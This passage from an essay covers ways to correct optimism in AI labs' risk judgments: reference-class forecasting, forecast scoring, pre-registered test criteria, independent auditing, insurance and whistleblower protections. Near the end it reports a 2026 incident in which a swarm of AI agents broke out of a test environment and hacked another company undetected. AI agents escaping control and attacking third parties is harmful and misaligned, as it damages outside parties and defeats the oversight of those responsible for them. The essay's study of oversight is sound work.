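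There is fairly good evidence that reference-class forecasting improves forecasts. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare it with common alternatives, including computer simulations and methods that track a project's progress, and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. Unlike Nemeth's students, the people who promote such projects want a particular answer, whether out of hope or to win approval. The method replaces part of their judgment with a number they didn't choose, so it doesn't need to make them less hopeful.

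Builders may still get to choose the reference class, and for an unprecedented technology nobody can be sure which one is right. Nobody had flown a space shuttle before 1981, but Feynman got a far better estimate than NASA's managers by starting with the record of other rockets. NASA in effect argued that those rockets were the wrong class when it claimed that a vehicle carrying people must be safer.

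Earlier AI models are an obvious reference class for a new one, but, like the shuttle's safe flights, they can't support a claim that the risk of catastrophe is tiny. If each release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, developers would still have a 55% chance of releasing 60 models without one. The early years of other hazardous technologies would give a higher estimate, but it may be too high because people tend to remember the technologies that ended in disaster.

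A lab would do better to ask a narrower question that its own records can answer: how often did a more thorough test reverse the staff's judgment that a model fell short of a threshold? Those past judgments would form a reference class for the similar one the team is about to make. The reversal rate wouldn't reveal the chance of a catastrophe, but it would show how far to trust the team's judgment. To keep hope from influencing which class they use, staff should pick it before they see the new results, or use several classes and report the range of rates.

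### Keeping score

Forecasting tournaments give people a record of how accurate their own forecasts are. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams, then had them forecast world events for two years. Forecasts were more accurate when people worked in teams, and when they took a short course in probability that taught them to use reference classes and average several estimates. Chang and colleagues (2016) followed the tournament for four years and found that training of under an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11%.

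The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it can be written as

B = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 20% of a lab's ambiguous results later turn out to be dangerous. An analyst who always says 20% will average 0.16, and one who always says 5% will average about 0.18. The gap is so small that it would take more than 100 forecasts to be reasonably sure who was better, which is far more than a lab is likely to have for major thresholds. Staff would need to forecast many smaller things as well, such as individual test scores.

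The tournament's volunteers mostly had no stake in the events, and evidence from people who do is discouraging. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, asked American football fans to predict games every week for a season. Although the fans could win money for accuracy and soon learned the results, they were as optimistic about their favorite teams after four months as after four weeks. Scoring can therefore reveal a forecaster's optimism without reducing it, but the scores would still help a lab decide how much weight to give her next forecast.

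People can also game the scores. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on steady earnings growth, shifted the timing of shipments to produce it. They warn that analysts could similarly raise their accuracy scores by answering more easy questions. Forecasters should therefore all answer the same questions, chosen by someone else.

### Fixing the rule before the result

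Writing down how a test will be judged before running it leaves less to interpret afterwards. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to evaluate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. People tended to give more weight to whichever qualification the man had more of, street experience or education. Those who committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' sex didn't discriminate. The experiment shows that people change a standard to get the answer they prefer, and that they can avoid this by committing to the standard first, though it didn't involve judgments of physical danger.

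Medical trials suggest that the effect can be large outside the laboratory. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied major trials funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit from the treatment. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. The researchers presumably hoped for good results in both periods. But other things also changed, and newer treatments may have had less room to improve on existing care.

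Boyle and colleagues warn that people who become overconfident while deciding may stop looking for information too early, so a rule should also specify in advance how much testing is enough. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have counted as crossing Anthropic's biology threshold, and such a rule would have provided the answer.

A fixed rule can be wrong, and a team that follows a bad one may feel safer than it should. Labs need to be able to correct their thresholds, as Anthropic has done several times. To limit rationalization, they could apply a revised rule only to the next model, unless the revision is stricter.

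### Making bad news easier to accept

The remaining methods try to weaken the motive itself. In self-affirmation, people spend a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them, such as family or kindness, before they read something threatening. In theory, people reject threatening information partly because it makes them feel foolish or bad, and remembering another source of self-respect makes the information easier to accept. Harris and Napper (2005) gave young women information linking alcohol to breast cancer. Among the heavier drinkers, those who had first affirmed a value rated their own risk higher than those who hadn't.

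This comes closer to self-reassurance than most of the experiments above, because the women were judging a danger to themselves. A 2015 meta-analysis of health studies by Epton and colleagues found that self-affirmation had average effects of 0.17 standard deviations on accepting the message, 0.14 on intentions and 0.32 on behavior. The effect on acceptance matters most for judging risk, and it is small. Self-affirmation might help an engineer who feels guilty about her work, but we have less reason to expect it to relieve a fear of dying.

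Bias that comes from fear might be easier to reduce by telling people what they can do about the danger, as Witte's model predicts. In the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations when they told people what they could do, compared with 0.21 when they didn't. The review didn't cover estimates of danger, but telling a team what it can do about a bad result takes almost no effort.

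### A protocol for an ambiguous test

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new model is good enough at hacking to need stronger safeguards. It could use the following steps, though nobody seems to have tested them together or with AI developers.

| Step | What supports it | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the test, write down which scores count as crossing the threshold and what an ambiguous score triggers | Hiring experiment, medical trials | That the team can choose sensible scores |
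| 2. Look up how earlier ambiguous results turned out | Forecasts of project costs | That old models resemble the new one |
| 3. Tell the analysts that they will explain their reasoning to a reviewer whose views they don't know | Laboratory studies, including Sedikides and colleagues | That it works against fear as well as pride |
| 4. Collect private estimates, then hear first from someone who sincerely disagrees | Schulz-Hardt and colleagues on dissent | The order of speaking |
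| 5. Ask whether the same flaws would matter if the score had been the opposite | Lord and colleagues | That it works for technical evidence |
| 6. Hold a premortem that includes the team's own mistakes | Studies of confidence, one study of risks found | The requirement to name one's own mistakes |
| 7. List the available responses before discussing the bad news | Health messages | That it improves estimates as well as action |
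| 8. Record the final estimates and score them later | Forecasting tournaments | That a few forecasts are enough to learn from |

A team that is short of time should keep the first two steps, which depend least on anybody's state of mind.

The numbers in this example are invented. The test has 30 tasks. The team agrees that 18 or more successes will count as crossing the threshold and nine or fewer as falling short. If the result is in between, the team will switch on the stronger safeguards and run a second test with ten times the computing budget. In the lab's records, four of ten earlier ambiguous results turned out to be crossings, so the team starts with a 40% estimate that an ambiguous result is a crossing.

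The model solves 12 tasks. The team leader privately estimates a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and one analyst estimates 70%. The leader points out that the model solved three of the tasks through a flaw in the test. Without those, the score would be nine, and the lab could release the model without the safeguards.

The analyst asks whether anyone would have looked for flawed tasks if the model had failed them. The team checks all 30 tasks and finds four that the model failed because a tool crashed. Engineers repair these four and the first three. The model then solves two of the four and one of the three, which brings its score back to 12.

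The analyst has also noticed that the model improved when it had more time. In the lab's records, models that later crossed the threshold were 1.5 times as likely to do this as models that didn't. The odds therefore become

(0.4 / 0.6) × 1.5 = 1,

or a probability of 50%.

In the premortem, everyone imagines that a criminal has used the model for an attack the team thought was beyond its abilities. One engineer writes that she gave the model poor instructions because she was in a hurry. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking such doubts by how likely they are to hold up, how much they would weaken the argument and how much work it would take to settle them. Her doubt ranks first because rewriting the instructions takes only an afternoon. The team already knows that it can switch on the safeguards and delay the release, so nobody has to treat 12 as if it were nine.

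In the second test, with better instructions and the larger budget, the model solves 19 tasks and crosses the threshold. The leader's estimate of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, and the analyst's 70% gets 0.09. The lab's records now show five crossings among 11 ambiguous results, so the next team will start with an estimate of 45%.

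## Does review by outsiders correct insiders' optimism?

A lab that follows every step of that protocol is still judging its own model. An outsider should have less reason to hope for a good result. In Bénabou's model, people get relief from denying bad news in proportion to what they stand to lose. An inspector who lives far from the chemical plant, and whose pay doesn't depend on what she finds, would gain nothing by explaining away the lagging valve. She also has no guilt to ease, because she didn't design it. Barrett and colleagues likewise think that AI developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems.

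This argument is weaker for AI than for a chemical plant, because a global catastrophe would affect outside reviewers too. A reviewer who believes that AI could kill everyone has as much to fear as the developers do, and differs from them only in not having their guilt or their financial stake.

An outside reviewer may also have a financial stake. If the company chooses and pays her, she will want it to hire her again. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which received about $25 million from Enron for auditing its accounts and another $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, and was sometimes auditing work it had helped to design.

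Even an unpaid reviewer may depend on the company for information, or may have trained with its engineers and stayed friends with them. Suppose the engineers at the plant miss 30% of dangerous faults, and the inspector would also miss 30% if she worked alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of faults get past both. But suppose that for half of the faults the engineers miss, she is bound to miss them too, because she learned the same methods or sees only the traces they give her. The share that gets past everyone is then

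0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.20.

She now catches about a third of the faults the engineers missed, instead of 70%.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest test of whether independence improves outside review comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court order has required factories there with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analyzing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently didn't take them all.

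*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, run with the state regulator at 473 plants. In a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

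The researchers also had the colleges test some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants there exceeded the limit for particles from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would look both legal and plausible. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one.

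Changing the terms of the auditors' work was enough to improve their reporting, even when the auditors stayed the same. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system. Its staff had the same training and the same friends in both cases.

However, the trial is better evidence about dishonesty than about optimism. An auditor who invents a number without visiting the chimney knows she made it up. Sincere optimism might be harder to correct with money, as it was among Engelmann's volunteers. But the higher fee and the repeat visits in Gujarat also gave auditors a reason to collect better evidence.

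Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Honest reports seem to have changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

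Because the reforms were introduced together, we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depends on the others. Auditors could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked, and rechecking alone would do little about auditors who hoped a lenient report would get them rehired. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline, but the researchers hadn't randomized the bonus.

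Gujarat then adopted the parts that were easiest to run. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor the regulator has any say. But in 2019 officials were still only reading the reports, not sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the practicable suggestions. Without repeat measurements, nobody can tell whether the reports have stayed accurate.

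India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But when an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails if the official gives written reasons and a senior civil servant approves. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audits.

If an AI regulator could copy only one feature of the trial, it should be that the company neither chose nor paid its auditor. The next priority would be repeat checks, which are possible for part of the work. A second team could rerun a sample of hacking tests without warning and compare the scores. It couldn't check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the same way, because that chance, unlike pollution from a chimney, can't be measured directly.

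### Independence at NASA and Boeing

In 2003 the board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent technical authority inside NASA, a body of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only people able to waive them. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under those rules, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on the boosters six times, and shuttle managers could not have decided for themselves that the foam strike on Atlantis wasn't an anomaly.

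NASA gave the role to its chief engineer, then spread much of it among officials at its field centers who don't answer to the project managers. An important test of this arrangement came in June 2006, when managers met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. The chief engineer and the chief safety officer both recommended waiting until engineers had redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, though he accepted that foam might damage the shuttle. Because the crew could have taken refuge in the International Space Station, the two men did not try to block the flight. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

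This was a clear improvement on Challenger, when the officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. Griffin heard the objections, knew who was making them and explained publicly why he disagreed. The authority could make sure that the person in charge received bad news, but it didn't have the final say and couldn't make him give the news more weight. The safe landing, like the shuttle's earlier ones, is weak evidence about who was right.

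In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, outside review failed to stay independent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of Boeing's employees check the company's designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than most government inspectors could, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers. In an internal survey in 2016, while Boeing was developing the MAX, 39% of respondents reported perceiving undue pressure.

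The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Late in development, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but a safety analysis it had given the FAA still used the smaller number. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result. Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people.

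Even an inspector who didn't share Boeing's optimism could have approved the 737 MAX on the information the FAA had. But the FAA also failed to act decisively on its own estimate. After the first crash, its analysts calculated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency relied on a warning to pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

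Brundage and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX that AI companies shouldn't certify themselves, and that auditors need their own technical expertise or they can become "rubber stamps." Both lessons are sound, but the FAA's response to the first crash shows that a reviewer also has to be willing to stop something that a large company and its customers are already using.

### What outside evaluators see at AI labs

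No frontier AI lab faces anything like the Gujarat system. Labs mostly decide which outsiders to invite, what to show them and for how long. The table lists the main arrangements that Brundage and colleagues described in January 2026.

| Outside evaluator | Lab | What the evaluator saw |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | OpenAI, Anthropic | Models before release, with deeper access in some trials, such as to a model's written reasoning |
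| METR | Anthropic | Test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards, for a report on the risk of sabotage |
| METR | OpenAI | A new coding model, plus private statements about what OpenAI expected future models to do |
| Several outside reviewers | OpenAI | Drafts of the risk assessment for a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish |
| Evaluators the lab doesn't name | Google DeepMind | Little public detail |

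Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent about inviting outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, often for a few weeks or even days. Few, if any, had seen training data or a model's internal workings. Evaluators also ran into mundane problems, such as strict limits on the number of questions or a lab changing the model halfway through a test.

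By November, METR had gone considerably further at Anthropic by studying the company's overall pace of progress. This matters because outsiders can't tell from a model's test scores how a company is using its models internally.

Philanthropists and the labs fund outside evaluation, while governments fund their own institutes. An evaluator that takes no money from a lab still isn't fully independent, because it needs the lab's permission to see the next model and might not get it after embarrassing the lab. Donors, however, may prefer evaluators who find something alarming.

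Confidential contracts, which each lab negotiates separately, usually determine what evaluators may publish. OpenAI has released excerpts from its agreements, and a group of evaluators has proposed standard terms, but the public can rarely see what a particular evaluator agreed to. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a biology test could help someone build a weapon, and a published test can end up in a model's training data. But secrecy also means that when an evaluator mentions no problem, readers can't tell whether there was one.

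The contracts don't always prevent criticism, as METR's public disagreements with Anthropic over automated research show. But there seems to be no clear case from 2026 of a lab publicly reversing a conclusion about a model because an outside reviewer disagreed. The closest is Anthropic's announcement to investors about the threshold for speeding up AI research. METR's doubts may have contributed, but Anthropic cited its own progress. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's biology tests ended up agreeing with the company.

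That record doesn't prove outside review is useless. A lab may change its mind after seeing a draft, before anyone outside knows what it first believed. The reviewers may also have agreed with the labs because the labs were right. To find out how much difference reviewers make, a lab could record its conclusion before the review begins and later publish it alongside the final version. If the two never differed over dozens of reviews, it would be worth asking whether the reviewers were too deferential.

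### What a proper audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to replace these arrangements with audits of the whole company. A lab can have a well-behaved public model and a riskier one that it uses internally, or good filters on a product whose weights are easy to steal. Auditors who examine only the public model could describe it correctly and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at internal models, computing hardware and how executives make safety decisions.

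Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, they spend months interviewing staff, repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers are using. At the third, they have full access to everything for years. The fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception, even by a company or country that is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more, which is little compared with what these companies spend on computing.

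The first two levels might correct ordinary optimism fairly well. A team that has convinced itself of a generous interpretation of a test isn't trying to hide anything, so an auditor who repeats the test has a good chance of noticing the bias. Auditors would also choose their own measures of success and could register them in advance.

But the proposal doesn't require the most important feature of the Gujarat trial, payment by someone other than the audited company, until its third level, which Brundage and colleagues thought might become feasible in early 2027 at best. At the second level, auditors would have to disclose their terms, avoid relying too heavily on one client and wait before moving between a lab and an audit firm. These rules would help, but the lab could still choose a firm it expected to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for urgent research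 into alternatives, such as an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. They don't recommend one because, they say, there is little evidence about which would work best.

Assigning auditors at random would be hard while there are so few of them. In their paper, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Many experts also own shares in the labs. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lab's shareholders from leading its audit but let them assist if they disclosed their shares, because excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could win business from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a motive to see a need for it.

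### Insurers as judges

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, which should make it a more careful judge than a consultant who collects the same fee either way. Unlike the builders, it has no guilt about the technology and no years of work to defend. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance reduces harm. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because people take less care when someone else will pay for their accidents. It reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

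Trout thinks there is most room for improvement where a company couldn't pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a lab with $500 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is only $5 billion because it can't lose more than it owns. Even if it estimated the risk perfectly, it would have too little reason to prevent the accident. Overconfident founders make this worse. They would find a high premium hard to explain away, and Trout includes optimism among the biases that an insurer could correct.

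The record of insurers in other industries is mixed. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or have encouraged clients to treat safety as a formality and hide information that could be used against them in court. Competition can also favor the most optimistic insurer. If ten firms estimate a lab's risk and the lab buys the cheapest policy, it will tend to choose the firm that underestimated the risk most. The effect is similar to the one in Bostrom's model of ten people deciding whether to go ahead with a project.

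Trout proposes a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they own together. Each lab would have a reason to object if another was careless, since they would all share the losses. The law would forbid a lab from insuring itself through a company it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance firm, although the firm didn't fund the research. A shared insurer would remove the problem of the cheapest bid, but if every lab overlooked the same risk, an insurer they owned together might well overlook it too.

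Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and some have responded by excluding harm from AI altogether. Excluding a risk may be sensible, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. And insurance can't make labs more careful about extinction, because no one would be left to make a claim. Insurers are better suited to judging disasters that would frighten a lab but that the insurer could survive.

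### What the law requires

SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

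The European Union goes somewhat further. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models but doesn't require an outsider to do it. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to independent outside evaluations before and after release. The code exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and companies that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exemption could matter a lot, because there are few evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

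Under the code, a company still finds its own evaluator. But the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model in some circumstances, such as when it suspects a serious risk, and appoint independent experts to do so. That power comes closest to what Duflo and colleagues tested, because the company would not choose the evaluator.

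## Does protecting people who speak up or leave bring out bad news?

An outside evaluator sees mostly what a lab shows her, so she may need an employee to tell her where to look. Boeing's test pilot knew how dangerous a malfunction could be years before the FAA did. Protecting employees can bring out such knowledge, but only if somebody inside has noticed a danger and still believes it is real. In Bénabou's model, workers who have adopted their boss's denial have no doubts to report. The accounts Mills collected from worried staff suggest that such denial isn't the main obstacle at the leading AI labs, where plenty of people have doubts.

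### Why bad news stops on its way up

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). 85% of them said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being punished or being seen by colleagues as troublemakers. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference.

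People also dislike spoiling someone else's hopes, even when they have nothing to lose. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people were less willing to pass a message to a stranger when it was bad news, although they had not caused it. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson later asked people to tell a test-taker that he had passed or failed. Participants took about twice as long to announce a failure, but only when they thought the test-taker could see them. This suggests that they worried more about how they looked than about his feelings, and that an anonymous channel might help.

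Fear and futility can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose an employee thinks that her lab is about to release a model with a serious flaw. She will report it if

h × b > r × c,

where h is the chance that her report prevents the release, b is what preventing it is worth to her, r is the chance that the company punishes her and c is what the punishment would cost. Say that b is $200,000, h is 10%, r is 5% and c is $1 million, mostly in shares she would lose. The report is then worth $20,000 to her and has an expected cost of $50,000, so she keeps quiet. A law that halves the risk of punishment lowers the cost to $25,000, which still isn't enough. If her managers instead became three times as likely to act on reports, the report would be worth $60,000 and she would make it without any new protection. The numbers are invented, and few people put a price on their conscience, but they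 show why a legal shield may achieve little at a company that ignores what it hears.

Bad news can also reach the right office and stop there. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. The bank lacked a reason to believe the test result, which nobody had needed protection to report.

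### Hospital units that recorded more mistakes

In a 1990s study of teamwork, Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found that recorded rates differed about tenfold. The better-led units had higher rates, the opposite of what she had expected. She suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to admit mistakes. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates or her survey results then observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff talked about errors. His ranking matched the recorded rates almost perfectly.

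For example, if one unit makes 20 errors and records 80% of them, its total is 16. A second unit that makes 40 errors but records only 20% of them has a total of 8, so it looks safer even though it makes twice as many errors. Edmondson studied only eight units, so she couldn't rule out other explanations, such as sicker patients who needed more drugs. She had good evidence that openness affects how many errors are recorded, but none that the open units harmed fewer patients.

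Edmondson called this openness psychological safety. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, she defined it as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Members can admit a mistake or ask a naive question without expecting humiliation. In 2006 she and Ingrid Nembhard surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors generally felt safer speaking up than nurses and respiratory therapists did, but the gap was smaller where the leading doctors invited and appreciated others' contributions. Staff who felt safer also took more part in improving care.

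A 2017 meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people. Psychological safety was associated with more information sharing, more learning and better performance. Much of this evidence comes from surveys that asked the same people about their team's climate and its behavior at about the same time, so people who liked their team may have rated both generously.

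The link with accidents is less certain. Kroll and colleagues note that research on open and diverse teams has measured productivity and profit more often than safety. Research on accidents has mostly measured safety climate, which is how much workers think their employer prioritizes safety. In a 2009 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Michael Christian and three colleagues found fewer accidents and injuries in groups with a better safety climate. But Jeremy Beus and three colleagues found in 2010 that past injuries predicted the climate somewhat better than the climate predicted later injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will naturally rate their employer's commitment to safety lower.

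As in Edmondson's units, the number of problems an AI lab admits is, by itself, weak evidence of how many it has. Anthropic published an unusual amount of bad news about itself in 2026. This could be because it had more problems than its rivals, or because it looked harder and admitted more. An evaluator could find out by searching a sample of each lab's records for incidents and calculating what share the staff had already reported.

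### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

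The near miss led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA set up and funds the system, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send alerts to whoever can fix them.

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA may still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. Protection from penalties gives people a selfish reason to report their own mistakes, which are the ones they would otherwise be most tempted to explain away or forget.

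NASA now receives more than 100,000 reports in a typical year and has collected over two million. This is strong evidence that people will disclose mistakes to a recipient that can't punish them. The evidence that the system prevents accidents is much weaker. Its analysts can point to particular hazards that someone fixed after an alert, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway. Fatal airline accidents have also become far rarer since the 1970s, but over the same period airlines installed ground-proximity alarms, and engines and training improved. Nobody has run a randomized comparison of countries or airlines with and without such a system. The reports also can't show whether a hazard is becoming more common, because people choose what to send.

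AI companies have no equivalent of this system. An engineer who left a safety filter switched off, or wrote poor instructions for a test, would have to tell the employer who decides whether to keep her. Kroll and colleagues think that reporting systems in aviation and medicine offer a model because people can safely raise a hazard and organizations face consequences for ignoring it. The aviation system is better at protecting people who report than at making organizations respond, since NASA can send an alert but can't order anybody to act on it.

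### What the law protects at AI labs

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic committed in its safety policy to let staff report breaches of that policy anonymously. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was still the only large lab that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some of this. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a large developer must give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report it inside the company. The developer must update the employee on its response every month and update the board every quarter. The monthly updates address the belief that reporting changes nothing, and the quarterly ones make it harder for a manager to suppress a report.

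The law also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. They need only have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The law protects all employees, including those who don't work on safety, when they report that the company has broken the law, for example by publishing a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that a company also can't adopt or enforce a contract that prevents employees from making protected disclosures.

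The gaps are large, though. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it has to come from one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control. Contractors aren't covered, although labs often use them to test models. It is unclear which employees count as responsible for catastrophic risk, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. An employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat, especially because the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer.

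The threshold of 50 casualties is a particular problem for people who report the kind of evidence that is easiest to explain away. A tester might think a model got a low score on a biology test because her team gave it poor instructions. She knows of no specific danger, only that nobody has ruled one out. If she goes to the attorney general, she can't be sure that a court would protect her. She would have a stronger claim to protection if her company had published the score as proof that the model was safe, because she could then report a misleading statement.

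Whoever receives a report must also be able to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* describes the attorney general's plan to hire an AI expert. It suggests that American insiders may otherwise take their concerns to Europe, where officials have opened their own reporting channel. Congress was still considering federal protections in August 2026.

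No employee seems to have publicly used SB 53's whistleblower provisions yet, though some may be using the internal channels, which are meant to be confidential. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Those summaries may show how many incidents companies reported, but not whether employees kept quiet about others.

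Protecting people who speak up doesn't help when nobody knows the bad news. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the escape in the preceding weeks, and blames the company's internal culture. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Better protection might have helped if employees saw the signs and felt unable to speak, but if they missed the signs, the company needed better monitoring.

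### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About two months after METR began to look into that attack, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had dealt with METR during its investigation.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the firings. Tomek Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of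 trust"* (2026).

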